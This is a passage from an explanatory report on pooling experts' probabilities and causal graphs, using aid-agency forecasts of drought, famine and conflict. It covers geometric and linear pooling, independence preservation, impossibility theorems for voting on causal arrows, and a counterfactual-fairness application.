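The best-known argument for geometric pooling is that it gives the same result whether experts update on new evidence before or after their opinions are pooled, provided they agree on how probable that evidence would be in each state. This property is called external Bayesianity. When a rain-gauge reading arrives, for example, the agency can pool its experts' opinions and then update the result by Bayes's rule, or it can ask each expert to update before pooling, and the forecast will be the same. Without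 this property, an official could influence the forecast by choosing when to pool.

The reason is easy to see in the formula. Let L(s) be the probability of the reading in state s. Updating multiplies each expert's probability for s by L(s), apart from rescaling, so the pooled score gains a factor of

L(s)^w₁ × L(s)^w₂ = L(s)^(w₁ + w₂).

The weights must add up to one for the evidence to count exactly once, a requirement that *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) derives by the same substitution. If both weights were one, the reading would count twice.

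Evidence that only rules out some states is a special case, because L(s) is then zero or one, and raising it to a positive power doesn't change it. As *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) explains, eliminating states leaves the ratios between the remaining pooled probabilities unchanged. Multiplicative pooling rules are a wider family that uses the geometric formula but allows the weights to have any positive sum. Elkin and Pettigrew can call this family externally Bayesian because they consider evidence of this kind.

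*LLM-Prior* (2025), a proposal for eliciting and combining prior distributions, recommends geometric pooling partly because of a theorem which it describes as showing that no other rule is externally Bayesian. As *Composite Bayesian inference* presents it, the theorem covers only rules whose result for each state depends on just that state and the experts' probabilities for it. *LLM-Prior* also cites a proof that geometric pooling is the only rule that always preserves log-concavity, a property of many single-peaked curves, such as the normal distribution. If two experts give well-separated bell curves for next year's rainfall, averaging the curves produces two peaks, while geometric pooling produces one peak between the experts' peaks.

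Elkin and Pettigrew question whether external Bayesianity is desirable. In their example, Daniel thinks a horse called Sugar probably won yesterday's race, and Fang thinks she probably lost. They seem equally expert, so they start with equal weights. When they learn that Sugar won, Daniel has the better record and arguably deserves more weight in predicting today's race, but external Bayesianity keeps the weights equal. Linear pooling shifts weight toward Daniel, and the same kind of shift makes it link drought to instability. An agency that wants its experts' successes on one question to count toward their weight on another therefore has a reason to accept some of the dependence that linear pooling creates.

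Because geometric pooling is not event-wise, it also lacks the marginalisation property, so dropping a variable before pooling can give a different answer from dropping it afterwards. In the collider example, geometric pooling gives drought and instability together a probability of 1/6 if famine is in the model and 1/4 if famine is dropped before pooling. The choice of variables can therefore change the forecast for drought even if every expert's opinion about drought stays the same.

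Genest proved in 1984 that a pooling rule can satisfy external Bayesianity, the marginalisation property and respect for complete unanimity together only if it is a dictatorship. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports a reply from Dennis Lindley and from Genest and James Zidek, who argued that a pooled distribution isn't one person's belief and needn't behave like one. That is a fair point about rationality, but it doesn't help an agency decide whether to plan for a risk of 1/4 or 1/6. At the least, the agency should settle its list of variables before it sees the experts' numbers.

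### Shared and private evidence

Whether geometric pooling is sensible also depends on where the experts' opinions come from. Dietrich and List recommend it for opinions based on shared information, and multiplicative pooling for opinions based on private information. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, tested the distinction with simulated sources whose evidence they controlled. When two sources started from even odds, saw independent evidence and each reported 80%, the correct combined probability was 94%, as multiplying their odds gives. Geometric pooling stays at 80%, which would be correct if both sources were repeating the same evidence. Tammet and colleagues show that it is also correct for sources that exaggerate by squaring their odds.

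Geometric pooling can understate the experts' combined evidence, as an example in Pettigrew and Weisberg's *Geometric Pooling* shows. Two people start with the same opinion about a coin's bias. One then sees 70 heads in 100 tosses, and the other sees 30 heads in a different 100. The geometric pool of their opinions is what one person would believe after seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses. Together they saw 100 heads in 200 tosses, so the pooled opinion is centered in about the right place but is less certain than it should be. Linear pooling does worse, because it produces an opinion with one peak near 70% heads and another near 30%.

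The order in which someone consults experts can also affect the result. In *Jeffrey Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg consider a person who revises an opinion after each report and adjusts related beliefs to match. They show that multiplicative pooling with a weight of one for each opinion is the only standard rule that makes the order irrelevant. Under equal-weight geometric pooling, someone who starts at 40% and then hears 80% and 60% ends at about 61%. Hearing 60% first gives about 67%. An agency can avoid this by collecting all the reports and pooling them once.

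### One expert's zero

Under geometric pooling, any expert with positive weight can veto a state by giving it zero probability. *Support for Geometric Pooling* (Baccelli and Stewart, 2020) shows that this can be an advantage when people start with the same prior. In that case, geometric pooling can match full Bayesian updating on everything they have learned, whereas linear pooling can do so only in trivial cases.

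In an example from Pettigrew and Weisberg, a coin will be tossed twice. Two people each give a probability of 1/3 to two heads, 1/3 to two tails, and 1/6 to each mixed sequence. One then sees heads on the first toss, and the other sees tails on the second. Each can now rule out two of the four sequences, and only "heads, then tails" remains possible for both. Geometric pooling gives that sequence a probability of one, which is correct. Linear pooling gives it only 1/3, and also gives 1/3 each to two heads and two tails.

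Pettigrew and Weisberg doubt that this is much of an argument for geometric pooling. Other rules, including one based on the harmonic mean, also give the right answer. And someone who hears another person's probability for every possible sequence can usually work out that person's evidence from which sequences have probability zero, so it would be easier to ask for the evidence.

In a causal model, a zero probability is more likely to come from an expert's theory than from observation. Suppose we change the famine example so that Expert 2 is certain that famine never follows a normal harvest. The pooled distribution then also assigns zero probability to that outcome, however little weight Expert 2 has. It therefore rules out conflict causing famine after a normal harvest, which both experts considered possible in the original example.

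The agency can forbid zeros, but very small probabilities cause a milder version of the problem. If nine of ten equally weighted experts give famine 50% and the tenth gives it one in a million, geometric pooling yields about 20%. If the tenth says one in a trillion, it yields about 6%. Linear pooling gives 45% in both cases. Few experts could explain choosing one of those tiny figures over the other, yet the choice changes the group's estimate more than threefold.

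## When a shared independence judgment should bind the group

Keeping a shared independence has a price, since it can mean overruling the experts on other points where they agree. Whether the price is worth paying depends on why the independence deserves to survive. The case that Bradley and colleagues make for preservation runs roughly as follows:

1. Experts' causal beliefs show up in their probabilities as independences.
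2. If every expert holds the same causal belief, the group should hold it too.
3. A pooling rule receives only probabilities, so it can't tell which shared independences come from shared causal beliefs.
4. It should therefore preserve them all.

An agency that knows nothing about famine beyond what its experts say has little reason to reject the causal beliefs they share. But the conclusion is much broader, since it also protects independences for which the experts have no causal reason, or for which their causal reasons conflict. Bradley and colleagues acknowledge this as the drawback of working from probabilities alone.

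### Independence by accident

Genest and Wagner thought that preserving independence meant giving up too much, and they concluded from their impossibility theorem that groups should stop requiring it. The theorem alone doesn't establish this, since one could equally drop another of its conditions. But the requirement does cover some very odd cases. Pennock and Wellman give an example that, adapted to the aid agency, would be independence between "drought without a rise in food prices" and "either a rise in food prices, or a good harvest in a year without conflict". No modeller would mind losing this independence, and a Bayesian network could not represent it.

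Simpler events can also be independent by accident. Suppose all the experts put the chance of instability at exactly 50%, whether or not there is a drought. They must then also regard drought as independent of "exactly one disaster". In a drought year, exactly one disaster means no instability, and in any other year it means instability, so the chance is 50% either way. If the experts raise their estimate of instability to 60%, the chance of exactly one disaster becomes 40% in a drought year and 60% otherwise, so the two events are no longer independent.

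Drought and instability remain independent after this revision. An independence that follows from missing arrows holds whatever numbers the expert puts in the probability tables, while an accidental one usually disappears when a number changes slightly. The agency can use this as a rough test to tell them apart, provided it has the experts' graphs as well as their probabilities.

Cases of accidental independence are a good reason to reject the requirement in its full form. They don't justify the dependence that linear pooling introduces between drought and instability, which are both basic events that the experts have causal reasons to treat as independent.

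### Learning which expert to trust

That connection might be correct, however. The pessimist gives drought and instability 90% each, and the optimist gives them 10% each. Suppose the agency is sure that one of them is right about both risks but has no idea which. By the earlier calculation, a drought then raises its trust in the pessimist from 0.5 to 0.9 and its probability for instability from 0.5 to 0.82. If the agency kept its probability for instability at 0.5, it would be ignoring evidence.

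Schwarz, in *When experts disagree on probabilities*, a 2008 blog post and comment exchange, defends the same kind of dependence between coin tosses. Expert A gives heads 90% on every toss, expert B gives it 10%, and both consider the tosses independent. A therefore puts the chance of seven heads in a row at about 48%, and B puts it at almost zero. Averaging these gives 24%, whereas averaging the single-toss probabilities to 50% and then treating the tosses as independent gives 0.8%. Someone who trusts A and B equally should not bet heavily against an outcome that A considers almost as likely as not.

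Schwarz denies that the averager is contradicting the experts. The claim that the tosses are independent can be a claim about the coin's objective chances, and a person can accept it without knowing those chances. Similarly, the agency can be certain that drought has no effect on instability and still treat a drought as evidence about instability. But if the agency ended a drought by seeding clouds, it would learn nothing about which expert to trust, so it should not expect less instability.

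But a coin is a special case. Both tosses depend on one unknown quantity, the bias, so whoever is right about the first toss is also right about the second. Drought and instability have separate probabilities, and an expert can be right about one and wrong about the other. Let r be the chance that the expert who is right about drought is also right about instability, and suppose the agency starts with equal trust in both experts on each question. After a drought, its trust in the pessimist about instability is 0.9r + 0.1(1 − r), which gives

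Pr(I | D) = 0.18 + 0.64r.

| r | Trust in the pessimist about instability, after a drought | Chance of instability, after a drought | Chance of both disasters, beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Linear pooling amounts to assuming that r is 1, while averaging and then multiplying amounts to assuming that it is 0.5. The right value depends on why the experts disagree. If the pessimist has recent reports from the region on both the weather and the politics, and the optimist has seen none of them, r should be close to 1. If the pessimist takes the drought figure from a climate model and the instability figure from general reading, being right about drought is little evidence of being right about instability, and r should be close to 0.5. I expect the second situation to be more common on a panel that mixes disciplines,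 and in that situation the link that linear pooling creates between drought and instability has no justification.

Wagner took a different view of a similar coin case in 1985. *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) reports his view that one should obviously average the biases first and then calculate the probabilities of the sequences, assuming the tosses are independent. This is sensible for two coins whose biases the experts judged separately, but for two tosses of the same coin, it would stop a head on the first toss from counting as evidence about the bias.

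It also matters whose opinion the pooled distribution represents. The commenter who raised the problem on Schwarz's blog came to accept the dependence as one person's belief, but still found it odd as a group's joint belief. After a drought, the pessimist still puts the probability of instability at 90% and the optimist puts it at 10%. If the agency published 82% as the experts' consensus, it would be reporting its own conclusion about their reliability. A full Bayesian treatment of the experts' reports would make that reasoning explicit.

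### Agreement for conflicting reasons

People can also agree on a conclusion for incompatible reasons. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls this spurious unanimity. The standard example comes from Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*. Two men have agreed to fight a duel, though either can back down. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5. Each is at least 85% sure that he will win, so the duel is worth at least 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 to him, and both prefer to fight.

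The two duelists can't both have an 85% chance of winning. Whatever odds they agreed on, at least one of them would have a chance of 50% or less, and the duel would be worth −2 or less to him. Gilboa and colleagues argue that society can't justify the duel by pointing out that both men want it, though they don't argue that society should forbid it. Mongin argues more generally that an outside observer should follow people's agreement only because of their reasons, and conflicting reasons don't support any one choice.

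Gilboa and colleagues propose that society should defer to shared preferences only when everyone agrees on the probabilities involved. They prove that, if society maximises expected utility, even this weak requirement makes its probabilities a linear combination of the individuals' probabilities. Excluding cases like a duel, which both sides favour only because each expects to win, therefore does not preserve shared independence, because the group's probabilities are still an average.

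Experts can agree on an independence in the way the duellists agree to fight. Bradley and colleagues mention experts who hold opposite causal chains. Suppose Expert 1 thinks fighting ruins the harvest and hunger then makes people leave, while Expert 2 thinks emigration leaves the fields untended and the poor harvest then leads to fighting:

- Expert 1: conflict → harvest → emigration.
- Expert 2: emigration → harvest → conflict.

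Both experts regard conflict and emigration as independent once the harvest is known. This agreement is more reliable than the duellists', because it is correct if either expert is entirely right, but it can be wrong if each is only partly right. If conflict and emigration both damage the harvest, the harvest is a collider, and a poor harvest in a peaceful year suggests that people have left. An agency that finds each expert convincing about what damages harvests should therefore reject the independence judgment they share.

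Agreement that depends on effects cancelling out is weaker still. Suppose both experts think drought makes conflict more likely by causing hunger, and less likely by bringing in relief convoys with armed escorts. Expert 1 puts each effect at 10 percentage points and Expert 2 puts each at 20, so both consider drought and conflict independent overall. If the agency trusts Expert 1 about hunger and Expert 2 about escorts, it should conclude that drought lowers the chance of conflict by 10 points. If the agency prevents the hunger, both experts would expect drought and conflict to stop being independent.

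Mongin has another example, in which agreement misleads because each person has private information. An urn contains many black balls and a few white ones, say 10%. Two people each draw a ball in secret and put it back, and an observer asks each of them how likely it is that they drew an even number of white balls in total. Someone who has drawn a white ball will say 10%, because the total is even only if the other person has drawn one too. If both say 10%, the observer can infer that both drew white and that the total is certainly even. According to *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024), Mongin and Marcus Pivato call this kind of agreement "complementary ignorance".

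Causal judgments are vulnerable to the same problem. Suppose drought leads to conflict only if herders move south and farmers have fenced off the wells. Expert 1 knows the herders will move south but assumes the wells are open. Expert 2 knows the wells are fenced off but assumes the herders will stay away. Neither draws an arrow from drought to conflict, although between them they know enough to draw one. In the urn case, hearing each other's answers solves the problem because each person can then work out what the other drew. But the agency's experts would probably have to discuss their reasons as well as their numbers.

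### Protecting only the independences with shared causes

Bradley and colleagues respond to Genest and Wagner by narrowing the requirement, so that the group must keep a shared independence only if the experts also share the causal judgments behind it. In the original famine example, all three experts think that neither rainfall nor conflict affects the other and that nothing in the model affects both. The group should therefore keep rainfall and conflict independent, even though the experts' graphs differ elsewhere. The narrower requirement doesn't cover the opposite chains. It doesn't cover the cancelling effects either, because the experts in that case agree that drought influences conflict.

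No pooling formula could apply the narrower requirement from probabilities alone, because two experts can give identical probabilities while one believes in a chain and the other in a fork. The agency therefore has to ask about causes and settle them before it pools any numbers. The narrower requirement also doesn't help with complementary ignorance, where the experts all make the same mistaken causal judgment. And an agency with good reason to trust the same expert about both drought and instability may still want its own forecast to link the two, as long as it doesn't mistake the link for a causal one.

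Wagner offers another way to avoid the impossibility theorems in the 2011 version of *Peer Disagreement and Independence Preservation*. A natural method of pooling meets weaker conditions than the theorems impose and preserves independence among any fixed, finite family of discrete variables. The agency could choose rainfall and conflict before it sees any forecasts, divide each into as many levels as it likes, and be sure that pooling will keep them independent if the experts agree that they are. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*, a 2022 survey, suggests a similar relaxation, in which the group preserves a given way of splitting the distribution into factors.

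Easwaran and colleagues find Wagner's solution "rather ad hoc". They argue that anyone can preserve particular independences by setting out to do so, and they want a general rule that preserves the right ones without anyone having to specify them. This objection is weaker if the specified independences come from a causal graph, because the missing arrows then give a reason for preserving each one. But under Wagner's solution, the experts' agreement on an independence isn't enough to bind the group, so somebody has to decide which independences matter, for reasons that aren't in the probabilities.

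Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two*, face the same choice when they separate basic events, such as rain, from combinations of them. They admit that no purely formal test can separate the two. They propose pooling the experts' probabilities for the basic events first and letting those results constrain the rest, partly because agreement about a combination can be spurious. For example, the pessimist and the optimist both give "exactly one disaster" 18%, but the pessimist thinks both disasters will probably happen and the optimist thinks neither will. Averaging their probabilities for each disaster and then multiplying replaces the shared 18% with 50%, which looks less objectionable once their reasons are known.

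To find the probability of a combination such as "rain and heat", Dietrich and List suggest using the pooled probabilities of rain and of heat together with an estimate of their correlation, which could itself come from pooling the correlations in the experts' opinions. For drought and instability, the correlation is

[Pr(D and I) − Pr(D) × Pr(I)] ÷ √[Pr(D) × (1 − Pr(D)) × Pr(I) × (1 − Pr(I))].

If every expert's correlation is zero, the average is also zero and the group keeps the independence judgment. Small changes of opinion also have small effects. If the optimist raises the probability that both disasters happen from 0.01 to 0.011, the optimist's correlation becomes about 0.011 and the average about 0.006. The group's estimate that both happen then rises from 25% to about 25.1%, whereas it would jump to 41% under a rule that switched to linear pooling.

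Averaging correlations doesn't always work, however. Suppose one expert gives drought and instability 10% each and thinks they always occur together, while another gives drought 10% and instability 90% and thinks they are independent. The averages are 10% for drought, 50% for instability and 0.5 for the correlation. These imply a 12.5% chance of both, which is impossible when the chance of drought is 10%.

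## Voting on causal links before pooling probabilities

Bradley and colleagues avoid such problems with two-stage aggregation, in which the group first settles on one causal graph and then pools only the probabilities that the graph requires. Every independence implied by the graph's missing arrows then holds in the result. The first stage is the hard part, because the group has to combine graphs with different arrows into one.

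### How a majority can vote for a loop

The simplest method is to vote on each possible arrow separately. This works well for the three famine experts from the beginning of the report. All three draw rainfall → yield and yield → famine, two draw conflict → yield, and two draw conflict → famine. Each of the four arrows has majority support, so the result is Expert 3's graph.

Another panel could be less fortunate. Bradley and colleagues imagine three different experts, who agree that rainfall affects yields but disagree about the rest:

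- Expert 1: yield → famine → conflict.
- Expert 2: famine → conflict → yield.
- Expert 3: conflict → yield → famine.

The arrows yield → famine, famine → conflict and conflict → yield each get two votes out of three. Together they form a loop, which none of the experts believes in. The agency can't build a Bayesian network from this graph, because the network requires an order in which every variable comes after its parents. Accepting every arrow that at least one expert draws gives the same loop. Accepting only unanimous arrows leaves only rainfall → yield, so famine would not depend on any other variable.

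In *Preservation of Semantic Properties during the Aggregation of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, Chen and Endriss (2017) find the same failure when people vote on which arguments in a debate attack which others. They relate it to Condorcet's paradox, in which one majority prefers x to y, another prefers y to z, and a third prefers z to x.

### An impossibility theorem for causal graphs

Bradley and colleagues prove that the trouble goes beyond majority voting. Their Theorem 1 concerns four conditions on a rule for combining graphs:

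- **Universal domain:** the rule gives an answer for every possible combination of acyclic graphs.
- **Acyclicity:** the group's graph never contains a loop.
- **Unbiasedness:** whether the group includes an arrow depends only on which experts draw that arrow, and the rule favours neither including it nor leaving it out. If every expert changed sides about an arrow, the group would change sides too.
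- **Non-dictatorship:** the group's graph is not always that of one fixed expert.

If there are three or more variables, no rule meets all four conditions.

The theorem is a special case of a general result about judgment aggregation, the study of how groups combine yes-or-no opinions on logically connected statements. Here the statements have the form "rainfall directly affects yield". They are connected by the ban on loops, because "A affects B", "B affects C" and "C affects A" can't all be true. Dietrich and List had shown in *The impossibility of unbiased judgment aggregation* that, for most sets of connected statements, every unbiased rule is a dictatorship.

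The proof for causal graphs is short. A set of experts is winning for an arrow if the group includes the arrow when exactly those experts draw it. Because the rule treats including and omitting an arrow symmetrically, for any set of experts, either that set or the set of all other experts is winning, but not both.

Suppose S is winning for A → B and T is winning for B → C. Let the members of S draw A → B, the members of T draw B → C, and everyone who isn't in both sets draw C → A. No expert has drawn the whole loop, so the rule has to accept these graphs. It must include A → B and B → C because S and T are winning, so it must leave out C → A to avoid a loop. The experts who drew C → A are therefore not winning for it, so the experts in both S and T are winning for it. Similar arguments show that the same sets are winning for every arrow, that the full panel is winning, and that the empty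 set is not.

If the full panel is split into two groups, one of them must be winning. Suppose that group is then split into P and Q. If P is not winning, then the set of everyone outside P is. Q is the overlap between that set and the winning group, so Q is winning. Repeated splitting leaves a single winning expert. Every other winning set must include this expert, since otherwise the overlap would be empty. The panel therefore includes an arrow exactly when this expert draws it.

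### Ways around the theorem

If the experts agree on the order in which things happen, and accept that causes come before their effects, every arrow points forward in time and no loop can form. The agency can then set the threshold for accepting an arrow as low as one vote. Bradley and colleagues think such agreement is plausible in at least some situations. Dating the variables also helps. In the example with the loop, Expert 2 may mean that last winter's famine led to fighting this spring and a poor harvest this autumn, while Expert 3 may mean the famine that will follow next winter. With separate variables for the two famines, both can be right. There is then less reason to allow loops, and Bradley and colleagues regard allowing them as a major departure from how most people understand causation.

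**Alignment.** Majority voting is also safe if the experts can be arranged in a line so that, for each arrow, all its supporters are on one side and all its opponents on the other. The majority's graph is then the middle expert's graph. The original famine experts can be arranged this way in the order 1, 3, 2, since Experts 1 and 3 draw conflict → famine and Experts 3 and 2 draw conflict → yield. The panel that voted for a loop can't be, because each of its experts is the only one to reject one of the three arrows, and whoever stood in the middle would separate that arrow's two supporters. An agency can check for alignment only after it has seen the graphs, so it needs another method in reserve.

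**Supermajorities.** Suppose an arrow needs k votes from n experts, and the model has m variables. Bradley and colleagues show that the rule is certain to avoid loops if and only if

k > n(m − 1)/m.

A loop has at most m arrows. If each arrow has more than n(m − 1)/m votes, then fewer than n/m experts left out any given arrow. Fewer than n experts therefore left out at least one arrow of the loop, so at least one expert must have drawn the whole loop, which is impossible.

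With ten experts and four variables, the bound is 7.5, so an arrow needs eight votes. A threshold of seven could let a loop through, because the experts could split into groups of three, three, two and two, with each group leaving out a different arrow of the same four-arrow loop. With 20 variables the bound is 9.5, so all ten experts must agree. Unanimity is already necessary with ten variables, since each expert could leave out a different arrow of a ten-arrow loop.

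Voting with a high threshold isn't neutral, because it favours leaving arrows out. In *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments*, Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern (2020) reject neutrality as a requirement because it forbids a rule they find quite reasonable, which is to include an arrow between two variables only if both of two models have it. But leaving out an arrow is also a causal claim, so a rule that favours omission isn't automatically the cautious choice.

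In *Graph Aggregation* (2016), Endriss and Grandi describe rules that let certain experts each veto any arrow. These rules never produce a loop, because the group's graph contains only arrows that every veto-holder has drawn, and removing arrows from an acyclic graph can't create a loop. Chen and Endriss show that if there are at least as many variables as experts, any rule that decides each arrow separately, treats all arrows alike and always avoids loops must give someone a veto. An agency can avoid giving anyone a veto by treating arrows unequally, for instance by fixing an order of the variables in advance and ignoring any arrow that points backwards.

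**Priority orders.** The group can also vote on the arrows one at a time and reject any that would complete a loop. The outcome depends on the order of voting. In the example with the loop, starting with yield → famine and famine → conflict gives Expert 1's graph. Starting with famine → conflict and conflict → yield gives Expert 2's, and starting with conflict → yield and yield → famine gives Expert 3's. A chair who knew the experts' views could therefore choose which graph the group adopts by choosing the order of the votes.

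**Distance-based rules** choose the acyclic graph with the fewest arrow-by-arrow disagreements with the experts' graphs, summed over the panel. In the same example, each expert's graph differs from each of the other two by two arrows, for a total of four disagreements. No acyclic graph does better, so the three experts' graphs tie. Endriss and Grandi add that such rules are typically too hard to compute for large problems, which is one reason computer scientists have developed special algorithms for consensus graphs.

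Finally, the agency can let one trusted expert draw the graph and consult the whole panel about the probabilities. Bradley and colleagues think this is sometimes an acceptable compromise. It makes most sense if the others can object before the graph is final, since a mistake in it will affect every probability that follows.

Alrajeh and colleagues write that none of these alternatives "seem that satisfactory" and propose merging only compatible models. Under their basic definition, models are compatible only if they agree on the causal relations between shared variables, so the original famine experts could not merge their whole models. This approach is mainly useful when the experts' models cover different variables.

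### When the vote rejects every link

A high threshold can remove causes that everyone believes in. The original famine panel has three experts and four variables, so the bound is 2.25 and only unanimity guarantees a graph without loops. Neither arrow from conflict gets all three votes, because Expert 1 thinks conflict affects famine only directly and Expert 2 thinks it does so only through yield. The unanimous graph is therefore rainfall → yield → famine, with conflict connected to nothing, even though all three experts think conflict contributes to famine.

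Bradley and colleagues raise a more extreme case, in which the experts all agree that one variable affects another but each names a different variable in between. Suppose three experts all think conflict causes famine. One thinks it does so by blocking food deliveries, another by raising prices, and the third by driving farmers from their land. Each route consists of two arrows, and each of the six arrows gets one vote, so none wins even a simple majority. Bradley and colleagues offer no solution and use the case to argue that a group may need to abandon arrow-by-arrow voting.

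A smaller model would sometimes help. If the agency leaves out deliveries, prices and displacement, all three experts will draw a direct arrow from conflict to famine. But the agency can then no longer use the model to compare a programme that protects food convoys with one that subsidises prices. If the experts agree on a time order, the agency can instead keep all three routes by accepting every arrow that gets at least one vote.

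At the second stage, a missing arrow can do more harm than an extra one. An extra arrow requires more probabilities from the experts, but they can still choose values that make it irrelevant. A missing arrow can impose an independence that nobody believes in, and no choice of probabilities will undo it. If no arrow wins enough votes, the pooled distribution makes every variable independent of every other. Bradley and colleagues leave open the problem of finding a rule that avoids loops without being too strict or too permissive. Where the experts agree on a time order, the greater harm from missing arrows is a reason to set a low threshold.

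### Pooling one table at a time

Suppose the agency has settled on Expert 3's graph. The joint distribution then splits into

Pr(R, C, Y, F) = Pr(R) × Pr(C) × Pr(Y | R, C) × Pr(F | Y, C).

The agency pools the experts' probabilities for rainfall and, separately, for conflict. It then pools their probabilities for yield given each combination of rainfall and conflict, and for famine given each combination of yield and conflict. It can use linear or geometric pooling at each step. Multiplying the pooled tables gives the group's joint distribution.

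For the pessimist and the optimist, this is the same as averaging each probability and then multiplying the averages. Disagreement about famine affects only the famine table. Under geometric pooling of complete states, it also changed the pooled chance of drought with instability.

Bradley and colleagues say that the method preserves a shared independence if the experts agree on the causal relations behind it and the group uses a "reasonable" rule to choose the graph. If the rule accepts arrows too easily, the independence can be lost. Suppose Expert 1 draws only drought → prices, and Expert 2 draws only prices → conflict. Both consider drought and conflict unrelated, but if one vote is enough to accept an arrow, the group's graph is drought → prices → conflict, which connects them. This may be an improvement, since each expert may know half of a real mechanism, but neither of them reached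 that conclusion. A threshold high enough to rule out loops also prevents this, because by the same counting argument at least one expert must have drawn the whole path.

The method does not generally preserve independences without a shared causal basis, such as those that arise because two effects cancel out. Every shared independence between variables survives in one case, when all the experts draw the same graph, the group adopts it, and no expert's probabilities contain an independence that the graph does not imply.

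Pooling by table also lets the agency vary each expert's weight from table to table, so it can rely mostly on the agronomist for yields and on other specialists for other tables. At the extreme, each table could come from a single specialist. However, Bradley and colleagues note that consulting a range of people can have advantages if they are all competent enough.

### What a dissenter's numbers mean

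Some experts will have to supply probabilities for a graph they think is wrong. Suppose the group decides that poor harvests lead to conflict, but one expert thinks conflict ruins harvests and harvests have no effect on conflict. This dissenter puts the chance of conflict at 30%, and the chance of a poor harvest at 80% with conflict and 20% without. To fill in its graph, the group must ask the dissenter for the probability of conflict given a poor harvest. Bradley and colleagues distinguish three ways to understand that question.

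On the evidential reading, the dissenter reports the probability of conflict given news of a poor harvest. The probability of a poor harvest is 38%, and the probability of both a poor harvest and conflict is 24%, so the dissenter reports about 63%.

On the causal reading, the dissenter imagines that something external, such as a plague of locusts, ruins the harvest. Harvests don't affect conflict in the dissenter's model, so the answer stays at 30%.

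On the hypothetical reading, the dissenter supposes that the group's graph is correct and estimates how strongly a poor harvest would then affect conflict. There is no formula for deriving this estimate from the dissenter's own model, and Bradley and colleagues leave the problem for future research.

The agency needs to choose a reading before it asks, because the two answers serve different purposes. If it multiplies the evidential answer of 63% by the dissenter's 38% for a poor harvest, it recovers the dissenter's figure of 24% for a poor harvest with conflict, which is what it needs for a forecast. But the evidential answer would exaggerate how much conflict the dissenter expects a programme to prevent by protecting harvests. The causal answer of 30% is right for that purpose, but multiplying it by 38% gives only about 11% for a poor harvest with conflict. The two readings give the same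 answer if an expert agrees with the group about the variable's parents, so the problem grows with the disagreement the vote had to settle.

### Does the direction of an arrow change the forecast?

Pennock and Wellman raise a more basic objection with an example in which two experts agree on the graph and the agency averages each entry in their tables. We can call the events a poor harvest, H, and conflict, C. Expert 1 thinks hunger makes people less likely to fight, and Expert 2 thinks it makes them more likely to.

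| Probability | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Arrow from harvest to conflict** | | | |
| Pr(H) | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Pr(C given H) | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| **Arrow from conflict to harvest** | | | |
| Pr(C) | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Pr(H given C) | 0.143 | 0.914 | 0.529 |

The upper half of the table gives H and C together a probability of 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30. If both experts reverse the arrow but keep their joint distributions the same, the lower half gives 0.63 × 0.529 = 0.333. The group's forecast changes even though neither expert has changed any forecast.

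Their Proposition 2 extends this result beyond averaging. No rule that pools each table separately and depends only on the experts' joint distributions can both respect complete unanimity and avoid dictatorship. If a variable comes first in the ordering, it has no parents, so its pooled probability can depend only on the experts' overall probabilities for it. If it comes last, with all the others as parents, its pooled probability given the others can depend only on the experts' probabilities for it given the others. These requirements amount to the marginalisation property and external Bayesianity, and Genest had already shown that only a dictatorship can satisfy both.

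A defender of two-stage aggregation can reject the premise that only the joint distributions should matter, because experts also have beliefs about the direction of the arrows in a causal graph. If they agree that harvests affect conflict, the agency should use 0.30, since 0.333 is the answer for a different causal graph.

This reply is stronger than it may look, because causal direction affects which questions an expert can be right about separately. How often harvests fail and how people react to a failure are separate questions. As with drought and instability, if being right about one is no sign of being right about the other, an agency that trusts the two experts equally should multiply the averages, which gives 0.30. The probability of a poor harvest given conflict is not a separate question in this way, because it depends on the answers to both.

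The reply is weaker if the experts disagree about the direction of the link and a vote or a tie-break settles it. The choice of direction can then move the forecast from 30% to 33.3% for reasons unrelated to anyone's probabilities. An agency that only wants a forecast could pool the tables in both directions and see whether the difference matters.

Even when experts agree on the direction of a causal link, averaging their probability tables can change a probability they all share. Suppose Expert 1 puts the chance of a poor harvest at 10%, and the chance of conflict at 80% after a poor harvest and 20% otherwise. Expert 2 puts the chance of a poor harvest at 80%, and the chance of conflict at 30% after a poor harvest and 10% otherwise. Both put the overall chance of conflict at 26%. Averaging their tables gives a 45% chance of a poor harvest, and a 55% chance of conflict after one and 15% otherwise,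 so the group's overall chance of conflict is 0.45 × 0.55 + 0.55 × 0.15, or 33%. The experts reached 26% for incompatible reasons, which partly justifies departing from it, but the agency should expect them to ask where the 33% came from.

### An application to fair predictions

*Pooling of Causal Models under Counterfactual Fairness via Causal Judgement Aggregation* (Zennaro and Ivanovska, 2018) applies the two-stage approach to an invented case in which two professors, Alice and Bob, design a system for selecting PhD students. The head of department wants the system to be counterfactually fair, meaning that changing an applicant's gender, along with everything that gender affects, would not change the system's prediction. A system meets this requirement if it uses no variable that gender influences.

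Alice and Bob agree that gender affects job experience, but only Alice thinks gender also affects which department someone studied in and, through that, their final mark. Zennaro and Ivanovska get around Theorem 1 by considering the arrows in order of priority, starting with those closest to the prediction. With two experts, an arrow has a strict majority only if both draw it.

The result depends on whether the head of department removes the variables that gender affects before or after the vote. If the head first removes every variable that either professor thinks gender affects, only the cover letter remains. If the vote comes first, the one-to-one tie removes Alice's arrow from gender to department. The group then treats the department as unaffected by gender, so the system can use the department, the mark and the cover letter. This system is more informative, but it is unfair if Alice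 is right.

In a follow-up, *Counterfactually Fair Prediction Using Multiple Causal Models* (2018), Zennaro and Ivanovska add numbers to the graphs but don't pool the experts' tables. They point out that the same variable can have different parents in different experts' graphs, so the experts' functions for it may not take the same inputs. They use the group's graph only to decide which variables the predictions may use. Each professor's own model then makes a prediction from those variables, averaging over the rest, and the head of department averages the two predictions.

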